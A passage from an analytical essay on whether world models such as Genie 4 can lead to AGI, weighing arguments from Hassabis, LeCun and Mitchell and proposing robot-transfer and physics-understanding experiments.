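LeCun and Google agree that text isn't enough. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Reed Albergotti of Semafor in June 2026 that he doubts models that improve themselves through text and code alone will reach AGI, according to a summary in 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). He thinks intelligence has to understand the physical world, which is why DeepMind works on video models such as Veo and Omni. He connected this with his 2007 research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and described human imagination as a physics simulator.

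This is an argument for having a simulator inside the agent, so it fits the claim about understanding better than the one about practice. Hassabis also no longer speaks as the head of Google DeepMind, which Koray Kavukcuoglu has taken over, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

LeCun supports the need for vision by calculating that a four-year-old has already received about as much visual data as all the public text on the internet, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. He assumes that some two million optic nerve fibres each carry about a byte per second. 雷峰网's transcript gives 60,000 waking hours, which can't be right because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. With a more plausible 16,000, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so the conclusion holds. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and a byte of text may teach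 more or less than a byte of vision.

Neither argument shows that AGI must be able to *act* in the physical world. A person who has never been able to move can still have general intelligence. Whether AGI includes the ability to load a dishwasher depends mostly on the definition, so experiments can't settle this premise. 虎嗅's *世界模型：AI通往通用人工智能的新路径？* (2026) reports a different doubt from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks nobody knows whether internal models of physical reality would produce the general intelligence researchers hope for.

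### Practice and transfer

Some evidence supports the premise that agents need varied practice. After SIMA 2 trained in generated cities, it also improved in generated natural scenes. LeCun sees the need for so much practice as a symptom of the real problem, which is that AI systems learn too slowly. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while driverless car companies have billions of hours of recordings. He measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn, and an agent that needs 10,000 practice worlds would score badly on speed.

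The teenager starts with 17 years of experience moving around, though. Generated worlds might give an agent a similar background, so that it needs only a little practice on each new task. If so, Google should be able to show that agents learn new kinds of tasks faster after training in Genie, as well as perform better on familiar ones.

Genie 4 can supply part of the practice. Its published scenes vary widely in appearance and a user can walk through them, so the premise is reasonable for finding things and moving around. But its sessions are short, and without a published physics score, the premise lacks support for handling objects.

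Transfer to the physical world has the least evidence. Training in other world models has improved how well policies perform on real robot arms, but in those models the robot's commands controlled the video. There is no published result of this kind for Genie 4.

A wheeled robot would make a good first test, since driving forward and turning are close to the controls Genie 4 already has. Google could train three copies of one policy, using the same amount of computation for each. The first would learn from real recordings, the second from the recordings and a conventional simulator, and the third from the recordings and Genie 4. Each copy would then control the robot as it searched for objects in real buildings that were not in any of the training data. To detect a rise in success from 50% to 60% reliably, each copy would need about 390 attempts. Detecting a rise to 70% would take only about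 90 attempts per copy.

Google could also vary the number of generated worlds from 100 to 10,000. At the developer price, 10,000 one-minute sessions would cost about $60,500. If success in the real buildings kept rising with the number of worlds, and the third copy beat the second, the argument from practice would be much stronger. If scores rose only inside Genie 4, the robot would have learned to navigate only the generated worlds.

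The claim about understanding needs a different test, like the one with the planets. Google could train Genie 4 further on a few clips labelled with the force of each collision, then check whether its force estimates for billiard balls, suitcases and cars all follow the same law. If they did, that would be better evidence of understanding than realistic scenes are. Outsiders can't run this test because Google hasn't released the model.
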